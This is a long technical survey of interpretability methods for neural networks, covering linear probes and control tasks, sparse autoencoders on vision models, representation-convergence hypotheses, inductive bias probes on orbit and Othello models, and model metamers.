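Researchers usually use a linear probe to find a quantity inside a network before they can edit it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. Suppose an encoder passes two numbers to its next layer, one that separates dogs from cats and one that separates beach backgrounds from grass, and the next layer multiplies the background number by zero. A probe on the two numbers would identify the background perfectly, but changing the background number would have no effect on later layers. Similarly, in SimCLR, probes recovered rotation information from the encoder output $h$, although the projection head removed nearly all of it.

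### Control tasks

A probe is a trained classifier, so part of its success may come from what it learns in training rather than from information in the representation. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that learns to label the vector for "walk" as a verb. Such a probe could score well even if the representation identified words but contained nothing about grammar.

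Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and relabels the whole text to match. She then trains the same kind of probe on the random labels, which it can learn only by memorising words. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

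$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 97% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 7 points, so memorisation could explain most of its success. Hewitt and Liang found that when predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. The neural networks were more accurate on a harder task, predicting which words in a sentence depend on each other. Redesigning them made them more selective but slightly less accurate.

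Control tasks can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on random labels. It ranked worst on selectivity of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests contradicted that ranking. Control tasks assume that a representation cannot contain the random labels. However, those labels depend only on the word, so a representation that identifies the word already gives the probe most of the information it needs to predict them.

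The control also has to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes still had a higher area under the ROC curve than the control probes, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. Ben-Shaul and colleagues did a similar check for images by comparing real classes with arbitrary but consistent groups. High selectivity does not show whether the network uses the feature.

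### How a sparse autoencoder works

Probes can find only features that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites a representation $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the basic version, the equations are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(h-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_k z_k d_k, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k z_k$$

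The vectors $d_k$ are the dictionary entries, each of length 1, and $z_k$ is the amount of entry $k$ in the mixture. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first term of the loss measures reconstruction error, and the second penalizes using more of the dictionary. Other versions drop this penalty and keep only the $K$ largest values of $z$.

The sparsity penalty can lead a sparse autoencoder to combine properties that the encoder represents separately. Suppose an encoder places the four pictures at $(\pm1,\pm1)$, with the animal on one axis and the background on the other. A dictionary with entries for dog, cat, beach and grass reconstructs each picture perfectly from two entries with a total activation of 2. A dictionary with one entry per picture is equally accurate, but reconstructs each picture from a single entry with an activation of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The loss is therefore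 lower with an entry for "dog on a beach" than with separate entries for "dog" and "beach".

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists such merging among the known failures of SAEs. An SAE may also split one concept across several entries, or learn a general entry that doesn't respond to cases that more specialised entries cover.

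### A dictionary for DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained to match a teacher's whole-image outputs and to predict hidden patches. DINOv2 represents each patch as a vector of 768 numbers. The SAE's dictionary had 32,000 entries, and it reconstructed more than 88% of the variation in these vectors using eight entries per patch. To make the dictionary more reproducible, the researchers required every entry to be a weighted average of real DINOv2 activations.

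They then trained linear classifiers and regressors for different tasks on DINOv2 and calculated how much each entry contributed to their outputs. If a classifier for rabbits has weights $w$, entry $k$ adds $z_k\,(d_k\cdot w)$ to the rabbit score. An entry with an average activation of 0.2 and an inner product of 3 with $w$ adds 0.6 on average. This measures what the added classifiers use, not what DINOv2 relied on during training.

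The tasks drew on different parts of the dictionary. Classification used the widest range of entries. For segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or region, the 50 most important entries all responded along the edges of objects. To study the entries most important for estimating depth, the researchers altered the images, for example by blurring away shadows, and grouped the entries by how their activations changed. The three main groups responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in the fineness of texture, although some entries responded to a mixture of these.

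DINOv2's losses include no term for edges or depth. But these cues help relate one part of a photograph to another, so a network could learn them without having depth as an implicit objective.

For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important entries was active nearly everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these entries "Elsewhere" concepts. The activity disappeared when the researchers masked the animal, so the entry was not simply detecting background. Someone looking at its heat map might conclude that the classifier relies on the grass around a rabbit, when the entry depends on the rabbit.

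DINOv2 also has four register tokens, extra vectors that belong to no particular patch. Hundreds of entries were active only on these tokens, and those the researchers inspected responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur.

### Are concepts directions?

SAEs rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores each concept as a direction, that these directions are nearly perpendicular, and that only a few are active at once. Several of Fel and colleagues' measurements fit this poorly:

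- The entries were more similar to one another than random vectors would be, and the most important entries for each task were more similar still.
- Some pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, such as entries for white and black shirts.
- Three entries, which encoded a patch's position, were active across the entire dataset.
- The patches of a single image varied smoothly along a few dimensions, even after the researchers removed the information about position.

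Some of this may come from the SAE. Fel and colleagues note that minimizing reconstruction error pushes an SAE to place more dictionary entries along directions where the activations vary most, which would make the entries similar. The smooth variation within images is better evidence, because it does not depend on the dictionary.

The Minkowski representation hypothesis instead treats a concept as a point or region. Under this hypothesis, each patch's embedding is a sum of several weighted averages, each taken over a few landmark vectors called archetypes. For a patch of rabbit fur, the sum might include one average over animal archetypes, one over colours and one over positions. Attention can produce such a sum naturally, because each softmax head outputs a weighted average of its value vectors and the layer adds up the heads' outputs.

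That argument applies to the attention layers of any transformer, trained or not, and other kinds of layer also contribute to a representation. The direct evidence is suggestive at best. Ten archetypes per image reconstructed the patches at least as well as the SAE, but each image had its own set of archetypes, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

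If the hypothesis is right, the activations of one layer do not uniquely determine the concepts. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles and also the sum of three line segments, so the hexagon alone is not enough to tell which shapes produced it. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow down the possibilities.

### How far to trust the extracted features

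In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) questioned how researchers evaluate vision SAEs, because a dictionary can be large and sparse, with nearly perpendicular entries, without those entries meaning anything to a person. They adapted a more direct test from work on language models. A language model takes captions of image patches and an entry's activations on them, and generates an explanation of what the entry responds to. The same model or another one then uses that explanation to predict the entry's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

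A user study checked the score against human judgements. On SAEs trained on DINOv2 and other encoders, standard measures such as reconstruction accuracy, sparsity and similarity between entries correlated neither with the new score nor with one another. Good values on these measures are therefore not evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, although this result does not refute it. The new score is also limited, because an entry for a visual pattern that captions leave out will score badly even if the network uses that pattern.

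The features an SAE learns also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 entries, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. This variation appeared in three language models and several kinds of SAE, and it was greater in SAEs that keep the $K$ largest activations than in SAEs with a sparsity penalty. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

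### Changing the image and changing the feature

If an SAE entry represents striped bellies, changing a bird's belly from plain to striped should activate it. Klotz and colleagues built pairs of synthetic images that differ in one such attribute. They used human annotations to match each attribute to a small group of entries, then checked whether the group switched on when they added the attribute and off when they removed it. They also ran untrained SAEs through the same tests. Their matching and response scores reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, but the existing measures they evaluated did not.

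Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but could respond less accurately to the changed images. Having more entries makes it easier to find some that merely correlate with stripes. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, changed the feature instead of the image. If $z_k$ is an entry's activation on a patch, they replaced the patch's representation $h$ with

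$$h' = h + (\gamma-1)\,z_k\,d_k$$

and used a separate decoder to turn the result back into a picture. A $\gamma$ of 0 removes the entry's contribution, and a $\gamma$ of 2 doubles it. Adding only the change to the original $h$ keeps the SAE's reconstruction errors out of the picture.

To test whether these pictures help explain an entry, they asked a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, which of two similar images activated the entry more. The table gives accuracy in percent for DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. Guessing would score 50%. NABirds and CUB are collections of bird photographs.

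| Evidence shown to the language model | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description of the entry | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Images with high activation | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| High activation, edited pictures | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| High and low activation | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| High and low activation, edited pictures | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

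The edited pictures raised accuracy by one or two points on birds and cars, where images with high activation can share many details, but lowered it on ImageNet. Images with low activation helped more. The edited pictures show how the decoder responds to a change, but this does not establish that DINOv3 uses the feature.

Another experiment by Gu and colleagues comes closer to showing that the network uses the features an SAE finds. Vision transformers often have a summary token, which gathers information from all the patches. The researchers traced a feature of this token back to a few SAE entries for patches in the previous layer. They then changed the patches along those entries' directions and ran the network's last layer. This affected the summary token's feature more consistently than changing the patches along the raw gradient did. The directions therefore affect something the network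 computes later, which a probe alone could not have shown.

### Features during training

SAEs can also help track when features appear. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained a small vision transformer for 300 passes through ImageNet and fitted SAEs to the summary token in all twelve layers at many stages of training. They trained the transformer with labels, so their results may not hold for self-supervised models.

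The study tracked each feature by applying its original SAE to other layers and training stages, and by finding the most similar feature in the SAEs trained there. It counted whichever match was stronger. As training went on, many features became easiest to detect in earlier layers than before. The average shift reached about 2.5 layers for the starting points with the most movement. Shifts towards deeper layers were rare. Most of the movement happened early in training, and features in the deeper layers settled first.

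After the first pass, 70 of the 825 sampled features responded mainly to one class, compared with 461 of 1,406 at the end of training. The network was trained with labels to separate these same classes, so the increase is weak evidence about how classes emerge without labels. Järve and colleagues used a single training run, and they acknowledge that their method may fail to find a feature again even when it is still present. They suggest repeating the study on a masked autoencoder.

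### Do separately trained models agree?

If two networks learn the same features from different starting points, the data and the objective probably shape those features more than chance does. *Social-JEPA* argues that the representations of different JEPAs should match up to an invertible linear map $A$. This change of coordinates keeps a zero error at zero. Otherwise, it multiplies the loss by a factor between the squares of $A$'s smallest and largest singular values. For example, a rotation leaves the loss unchanged, while halving every representation cuts it to a quarter.

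This argument shows which differences the loss allows, but not that two training runs will differ only in this way. It also works for nonlinear maps. For any invertible function $\varphi$, the encoder $\varphi(f(x))$ with the predictor $\varphi(q(\varphi^{-1}(z)))$ also has zero error. Identifiability theorems can rule out such maps, but only under assumptions about the data. *Social-JEPA* attributes the linear relationship partly to the architecture and the training process.

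The experiments trained pairs of models separately on different views of the same things, then fitted a linear map from the first model's representations to the second's. The table gives the share of variation ($R^2$) that the map explained on new examples. For smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, the two models saw each toy from angles 160° apart. For ImageNet, the two models were trained with different augmentations. MoCo v3 is another contrastive method.

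| Method | smallNORB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.882 | 0.409 |
| SimCLR | 0.678 | 0.437 |
| DINO | 0.811 | 0.283 |
| MoCo v3 | 0.987 | 0.358 |

JEPA came first on ImageNet, but MoCo v3 did better on smallNORB, so the results do not show that latent prediction always produces the most compatible models. The size of the agreement is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives JEPA's ImageNet value as 0.873. When the researchers shuffled all the pixels in the toy photographs, the map still explained 62% of the variation, so a fairly high $R^2$ doesn't require the models to have a shared representation of the toys' shapes.

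A linear probe trained on one JEPA scored 49.6% on the other without translation, and 51.7% after translation by the fitted map. If the two models had stored the same features in unrelated coordinates, translation should have made a much larger difference.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the broader Platonic representation hypothesis. As *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes it, models learn increasingly similar representations as they become more capable, even when their architectures, data and objectives differ, and may be converging on a shared representation of the world. The hypothesis would cover even a vision model trained only on images and a language model trained only on text.

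In one common test, researchers give photographs to the vision model and their captions to the language model, then compare nearest neighbours. If three of the ten photographs nearest to a dog photograph have captions among the ten nearest to its caption, the overlap is 0.3. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend when they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure of pairwise similarities that Grigg and colleagues used.

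CKA can also give high scores to representations that have nothing in common. Suppose two models give each of $n$ inputs $p$ independent random numbers. Their linear CKA will be about

$$\frac{p}{p+n}$$

With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for representations of 100 numbers and 0.5 for representations of 1,000. Larger models usually have longer representations, so their scores can rise even if what they learn is no more alike. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so one pair is more likely to match well by chance.

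Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores for randomly paired inputs. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards agreement on overall similarity then largely disappeared, while the trend for nearest neighbours remained. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs were close together, but not on how far apart they were. For example, two models might both place a dog nearest to a wolf and a car nearest to a bus, but one might put both pairs at distance 1 while the other puts the dog and wolf at distance 1 and the car and bus at distance 3.

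This agreement is much weaker than a linear map between representations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) therefore proposes ordering the tests from strict to lenient and describing what two models share by which tests they pass. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similarity scores may reflect spurious correlations and cannot by themselves establish that two models represent the same reality.

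*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the remaining trend also depends on the data, continuing in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. Separately trained vision and language models can even be more closely aligned than models trained to match images with text, but they are still much less aligned than two vision models or two language models. Part of the alignment may also come from human choices, since people write captions about the objects that photographers chose to show.

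### How representations can agree when features do not

The SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared were trained on identical representations, so their disagreement must come from the SAEs. Such disagreement can arise when a representation has no natural axes. Suppose the hue of a dog's coat varies evenly around a circle in a plane. One SAE might learn four dictionary entries at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and another four at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Both can reconstruct every hue exactly with at most two entries, and their average loss is the same. The two dictionaries span the same plane, but no entry in one has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any entry in the other.

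In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in language models. They estimated how likely each SAE feature was to reappear in another training run. The unstable features often belonged to small subspaces that did reappear, but each run divided those subspaces differently. In artificial data with known features of this kind, SAEs recovered the subspaces but not the individual features.

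Stable features also carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the representation and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features each had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of wording. The dictionaries may therefore share more of the useful structure than their 30% overlap suggests.

SAE features can also differ between separately trained models because the models scale directions in their representations differently. If a linear map stretches one model's representation along some direction, the same sparse combination of features still describes it exactly. But errors along it now add more to the SAE's loss, so an SAE with a limited dictionary will tend to devote more entries to that direction. Two models can therefore contain the same information and support the same linear probes, but still produce different lists of features.

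## Can behaviour alone show what a model has learned?

Some researchers study a model's behaviour instead of listing its features, but accurate predictions alone don't show what the model has learned. Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit without knowing Newton's law of gravitation, which also applies to falling apples and tides. A network that predicts orbits could be using either kind of knowledge.

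Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced the inductive bias probe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to tell such cases apart. They give a pretrained model a few examples of a new task and study how it answers cases it was not shown. The examples don't determine those answers, so the answers reveal which kinds of rule the model tends to learn. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should favour rules based on masses, positions and velocities.

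### The two scores

The probe tests a model against a proposed world model, a rule $\phi$ that assigns a state to every input. Suppose an agent moves between two positions on a line, and each input is a list of its moves. The state is the agent's final position, so "right" and "right, left, right" lead to the same state.

The researchers make many small datasets in which each state gets a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset $D$ and record its predictions $m_D(x)$ for other inputs. One score measures whether the model respects state, and the other whether it distinguishes states:

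$$R = P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big), \qquad S = 1-P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

A learner that follows the two states perfectly always gives matching answers within a state, so $R=1$. The two states get the same random label half the time, so $S$ is only 0.5.

| Learner | $R$ | $S$ | $2R-1$ | $2S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the states | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
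| Always gives the same answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses separately for each input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores but give no formula. In their results table, they define 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative. In their appendix, they define 0 as perfect and 1 as random guessing, but also state that larger values are better. The last two columns above show one rescaling that would fit the results table. On either scale, a model needs to do well on both scores, because always giving the same answer does well on one and guessing at random does well on the other.

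### Planetary orbits

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded the coordinates of every body at weekly or six-monthly intervals and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that predicting a position meant predicting tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the 20 billion tokens.

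The model predicted orbits with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was 0.000037, compared with 0.040 for a baseline that repeats the previous position.

The inductive bias probe gave a different result. Because the states here are continuous, the researchers used weighted sums of the state's components as labels. They compared the model with an oracle that received the true state. After fine-tuning, the model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar ones.

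They also fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force, whose size Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The model saw the correct force vectors at 1% of the points on our own solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. A simple method that received the true state and used the two most similar labelled examples did well, so the labels were sufficient for a learner that knew the state.

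In a larger version, they fine-tuned the model on the size of the force in about 9,000 systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, including

$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which leaves out distance altogether. Another formula contained the sine of the reciprocal of a sine. The method that knew the true state yielded Newton's law all five times.

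Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because all five samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned model. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when no short formula fits, which probably explains why the formulas differed. The result still shows that the fine-tuned model did not apply Newton's law.

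A smaller test covered o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three large language models from 2025. Each prompt listed 450 positions along an orbit and the size of the force at ten of them, without explaining that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Yet such models can state Newton's law when asked, so a model that fails this kind of test may still know the law and not have applied it to the new task.

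### Lattices and Othello

The lattice experiment uses the line from the example above, with two to five positions. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing tiles, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's tiles. The state is the full 8-by-8 board, but the model's input is only the list of moves.

Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict the next move. The networks' top choices were always legal on the lattice and legal at least 99% of the time in Othello. The table gives the rescaled scores for a five-position lattice and for Othello, with untrained networks for comparison. RNN stands for recurrent neural network, and Mamba is a newer recurrent design.

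| Network | Lattice, respects | Lattice, distinguishes | Othello, respects | Othello, distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, untrained | 0.346 | 0.749 | 0.228 | 0.990 |
| RNN, pretrained | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| Mamba, untrained | 0.260 | 0.771 | 0.303 | 0.929 |
| Mamba, pretrained | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |

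On the lattice, pretraining improved both scores for the recurrent models. In Othello, it didn't change the transformer's score for respecting state, and it made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states with the same legal next moves. On a five-position lattice, for example, all three moves are legal from each of the middle positions. The researchers therefore split the second score by whether two different states allow the same moves. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. All five kinds of network also scored lower on both tasks when the legal moves were the same. When they fine-tuned a Mamba model to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

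Neither result rules out the simpler explanation that the network represents every square correctly but tends to give similar boards similar answers. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more tiles in common, and the lattice's middle positions are close together, so such a network would show the same gap. A few wrong squares can also, by chance, leave the legal moves unchanged.

Pretraining did help with less arbitrary tasks. The pretrained transformer could learn to identify which colour had more tiles, reaching 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without pretraining. The pretrained model had evidently learned something useful about the board that its two earlier scores did not reflect.

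### Why probes still find the board

Earlier work had found that a transformer can represent the Othello board internally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known case, Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained only on lists of moves. Their probes recovered the full board from the model's activations. Because the probes were nonlinear, they might have computed the board themselves instead of reading it from the model. But when the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board.

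Later researchers found that linear probes also work if they label each square "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) likewise reports that shifting activations along these probes' directions changed the model's behaviour.

A network can use the board to choose legal moves without relying on it in a new task. Its representation may also contain the last few moves, for example, and fine-tuning on 100 random labels could teach it to predict labels from those moves instead. The network would then give different labels to two games that reach the same board by different routes, which lowers its score for respecting state even though it still represents the board.

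Some squares are also less useful than others for predicting the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) compared squares that affect the next legal moves with squares that do not. Linear probes recovered the relevant squares better at every layer, but still recovered the irrelevant ones better than chance.

To explain this, Rofin and colleagues split each training update into three parts. The direct part comes from the next prediction. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions, which can use information from the current position through attention. The shared part arises because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns at positions where a square matters also runs at positions where the square doesn't matter.

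They then retrained the model with the same random seed and data, and measured how far each part moved the features towards their final values. The direct part helped the features for the relevant squares develop (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 12.4) but had no clear effect on those for the irrelevant squares (−4.7 to 2.7), which developed through the pre-cached part (0.6 to 3.1) and the shared part (2.9 to 9.9). This accounts for both sets of findings, because the model represents the whole board but represents the squares that determine the next move most clearly.

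The results of the editing experiments may not hold for every model. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested board-game models with move sequences chosen to provoke illegal predictions. The directions that most affected the board probe were almost perpendicular to those that most affected the next move, which suggests a weak causal link between the two. However, the probe and the output layer read the same final vector, so earlier layers could still have used a board representation to compute the move.

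### Changing the tokens, the noise and the context

The orbit model's failure may come from how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) point out that each of the 7,000 coordinate bins starts with a random vector, so the vectors of neighbouring bins are unrelated until training relates them. In the released model, the best linear readout of a bin's true coordinate reached an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. A network that cannot measure distance accurately will struggle to compute a force that depends on distance.

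In a simpler test with sine waves, the unexplained share of the variation followed

$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Continuous coordinates avoid the bins, but Vafa and colleagues found that they worked less well. Liu and colleagues trace this to small errors that build up when a model predicts from its own earlier predictions, sometimes until the predicted planet falls into the sun. Adding noise to the past positions during training made the model more robust to these errors, and continuous coordinates then outperformed bins at every amount of data they tried.

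This still did not produce Newton's mechanics. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the parameters of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$) but the force less well (about 0.9). With a context of two, the pattern reversed, and the force reached about 0.999. Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction because

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\Delta t^2\,\mathbf a(\mathbf r_t)$$

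where $\mathbf a$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\Delta t$ is the time step. For a planet on a circle of radius 1 with $\Delta t=0.2$, the first two terms give (1.020, 0.199). Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, and the result, (0.980, 0.199), agrees with the true position to three decimal places.

The longer context gave more accurate predictions because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The prediction loss therefore favoured Kepler's approach when the context was long enough, and the researchers obtained Newton's by shortening it.

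Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about the original model. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the mass tenfold. Two positions determine a planet's velocity but not its star's mass, so a context of two would be too short for the original data. Liu and colleagues also used linear probes and did not test whether their short-context model applies Newton's law when fine-tuned on a new task. By the equation above, the force's components are roughly a weighted sum of three positions, so a linear probe could read them from any accurate model that retains its two inputs. The force's magnitude is not such a sum, so it is better evidence.

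### What fine-tuning measures

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to test. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and tried several ways of predicting the force. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the true force on 50 test sets outside the training distribution.

| Method | Correlation |
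|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw coordinates | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Small neural network on the frozen network | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, the deeper layers barely resembled the originals. In the neurons that changed most, speed and distance became harder to decode, while mass did not. So the pretrained network contained information about force that fine-tuning damaged.

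This doesn't mean the network learned Newton's law. Symbolic regression on the linear probe's output gave $1/r^2$ plus a leftover term involving distance and the star's mass, whereas the true law multiplies $1/r^2$ by both masses. Internò and colleagues also chose which layer to probe using the same 50 test sets, so 0.91 could be somewhat too high.

They blame the damage partly on narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That description fits the test on our own solar system, but the strange formulas came from a model fine-tuned on thousands of systems with different stars, so narrow data cannot easily explain the formulas.

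Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had been trained to simulate supernova explosions but predicted them badly. A linear probe for the gas's internal energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2, while full fine-tuning reached 0.71, presumably because the network learned to predict the energy during fine-tuning.

Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that includes the method of adaptation, so their scores describe the weights and the fine-tuning together. In their own checks, raising the number of fine-tuning examples from 10 to 500 lowered the Othello transformer's score for respecting state from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its score for distinguishing states from 0.36 to 0.85. Such scores are relevant to someone who plans to fine-tune a model in the same way. To support a claim about what the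 model learned in pretraining, results must hold across several methods of adaptation and, ideally, agree with those from a frozen probe.

### Inputs that only the model confuses

Researchers can also ask which inputs a model treats as the same. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations as a real one at a chosen layer. If $f_\ell(x)$ is the activation of layer $\ell$ for a photograph $x$, the search looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

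$$\|f_\ell(x')-f_\ell(x)\|^2$$

People then try to recognise $x'$. The search requires access to the activations, so only the human half of the test is purely behavioural.

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes how Feather and colleagues (2023) applied this to more than a dozen vision networks. People sorted the images into 16 categories. They could recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and accuracy fell almost to chance. Two models of hearing gave a similar result with spoken words.

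According to *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), people often could not recognise late-layer metamers from either supervised or unsupervised networks. Feather and colleagues improved recognition most with adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs with small changes chosen to mislead it, but the metamers were still not fully recognisable.

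A toy encoder that adds the brightness of two pixels gives the same output for (3, 1) as for (100, −96). If no training photograph resembles the second pair, the loss doesn't penalise the encoder for this. Similarly, a self-supervised network can learn to ignore the crops and colour changes used in training, along with many other differences that nobody chose for it to ignore.

Some of these confusions are specific to one network. When the ensemble study searched for a single image that matched several networks at once, it produced recognisable metamers even for late layers.

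The search method also affects which images are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find images that a network treats alike. For late layers of standard networks, other networks classified these images far more accurately than they classified metamers, although the images differed more from the original photograph. People might judge the images differently, since the comparison used only networks as observers. Metamers prove that a network treats some images as the same when people would tell them apart, but they may be unusual examples of the images it treats this way.
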